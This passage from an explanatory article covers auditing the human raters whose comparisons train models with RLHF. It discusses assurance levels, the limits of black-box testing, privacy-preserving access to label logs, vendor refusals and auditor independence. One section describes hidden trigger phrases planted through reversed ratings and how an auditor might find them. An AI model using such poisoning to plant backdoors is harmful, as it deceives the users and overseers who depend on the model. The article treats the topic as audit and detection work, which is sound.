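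| Moderate | Clear statistics with more than one explanation | "One rater differed from independent raters on 52 of 100 comparisons, when we would expect about 25. The developer should remove this rater's work. We could not establish whether the rater was guessing or acting deliberately." |
| Limited | Testimony without a supporting record | "Three of 25 raters told us that reviewers asked them to prefer longer answers. We found no record that confirms this, and we cannot rule it out." |

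Brundage and colleagues recommend that the report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and explain anything the auditor left out or couldn't see. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication and to have its objections recorded. A rater whom the report criticises deserves the same chance, even if the report identifies the rater only by a code.

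### What an auditor can't learn from the model's outputs

Most outside tests of commercial models don't involve records like these. The tester has black-box access, which means sending the model prompts and studying its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and internal test results. The label log and recruitment file fall under outside-the-box access.

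Outputs can show that a model has a bias without showing where the bias came from. In their earlier paper on RLHF, Casper and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT models were more politically biased after RLHF, and say that the exact cause remains unclear. The raters' opinions, their instructions or the choice of examples might each explain it. With the label log, an auditor could compare ratings from different groups and under different instructions, which isn't possible from the answers alone.

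Checking a model's outputs is also a poor way to find a hidden trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. An auditor who can see the ratings could instead look for a phrase that appears unusually often in one rater's reversed comparisons.

The auditor should still test the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system.

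The two papers' positions are compatible. If the label log suggests that someone reversed ratings about drug doses, the auditor can ask the model about drug doses and check whether the reversals affected its answers.

Auditors can get deeper access to the records while still protecting raters' privacy. Casper and colleagues describe auditors developing tests on mock data, then submitting them to run on the real data. For a rater audit, the vendor could supply an invented log in the same format as the real one. The auditor would use it to write the matching program, then watch the program run on the real log and take away only the results.

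### When a vendor refuses

The developer hired the auditor, but the vendor holds many of the records and may never have agreed to an audit. The developer should therefore have written a right of access into the vendor's contract before the work began.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that there should be a fair process for settling disputes. Suppose the vendor withholds test scores for 60 of the 300 sampled ratings, and the other 240 pass. The sample's fault rate is 20% if the missing scores count as faults and zero if they count as passes. The auditor should report both figures and say that the developer hasn't supported its claim.

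A vendor's refusal doesn't show that 60 ratings came from unqualified people, and it should never count against an individual rater, who has no control over the vendor's files. The vendor may have a good reason to refuse, such as privacy law. The auditor can then propose another test, such as asking the verification company for yes-or-no answers about each code. If the vendor rejects every alternative, the auditor has much more reason for suspicion.

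### How much assurance, and who pays for it

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which takes a few weeks, auditors accept most of what a company tells them. The next takes months and includes samples of logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. The top two involve continuous monitoring and aim to detect deliberate deception by the company. In January 2026, the researchers judged that neither was yet feasible.

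The invented audit uses second-level methods, though it covers only one part of a company's work. Auditors at that level can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If the developer and the vendor had colluded to forge the log, the test scores and the payroll, the audit would probably miss the fraud. The interviews would be the best chance of discovering it, since the companies would also have to persuade the raters to lie.

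Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a second-level audit might cost $1 million or more. The re-rating would account for about $17,000 of that (333 hours at $50 an hour).

Whoever pays for an audit can influence its result. The proposal says that payment must not depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may soften a report in the hope of more work or continued access. In other fields, regulators often start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that earned $1 million of its $4 million income from this audit would be at 25%. Brundage and colleagues concede that such limits may be hard to meet in a field with so few clients.

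Money for audits could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't recommend one. They do recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit.

The people making these proposals have ties of their own. Brundage launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies and some from the AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote the proposal. Donations from employees aren't payments from their employers, and the proposal can be judged on its merits, but an auditor with similar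 ties should disclose them.

A rater audit needs the same care with the vendor, which may be a future client, and with the people who re-rate the work. Many raters work for several platforms, so the auditor could easily hire some of the original 200 to check their own pool's work. Comparing keyed hashes of the two groups' identity documents would reveal any overlap without giving the auditor anyone's name.
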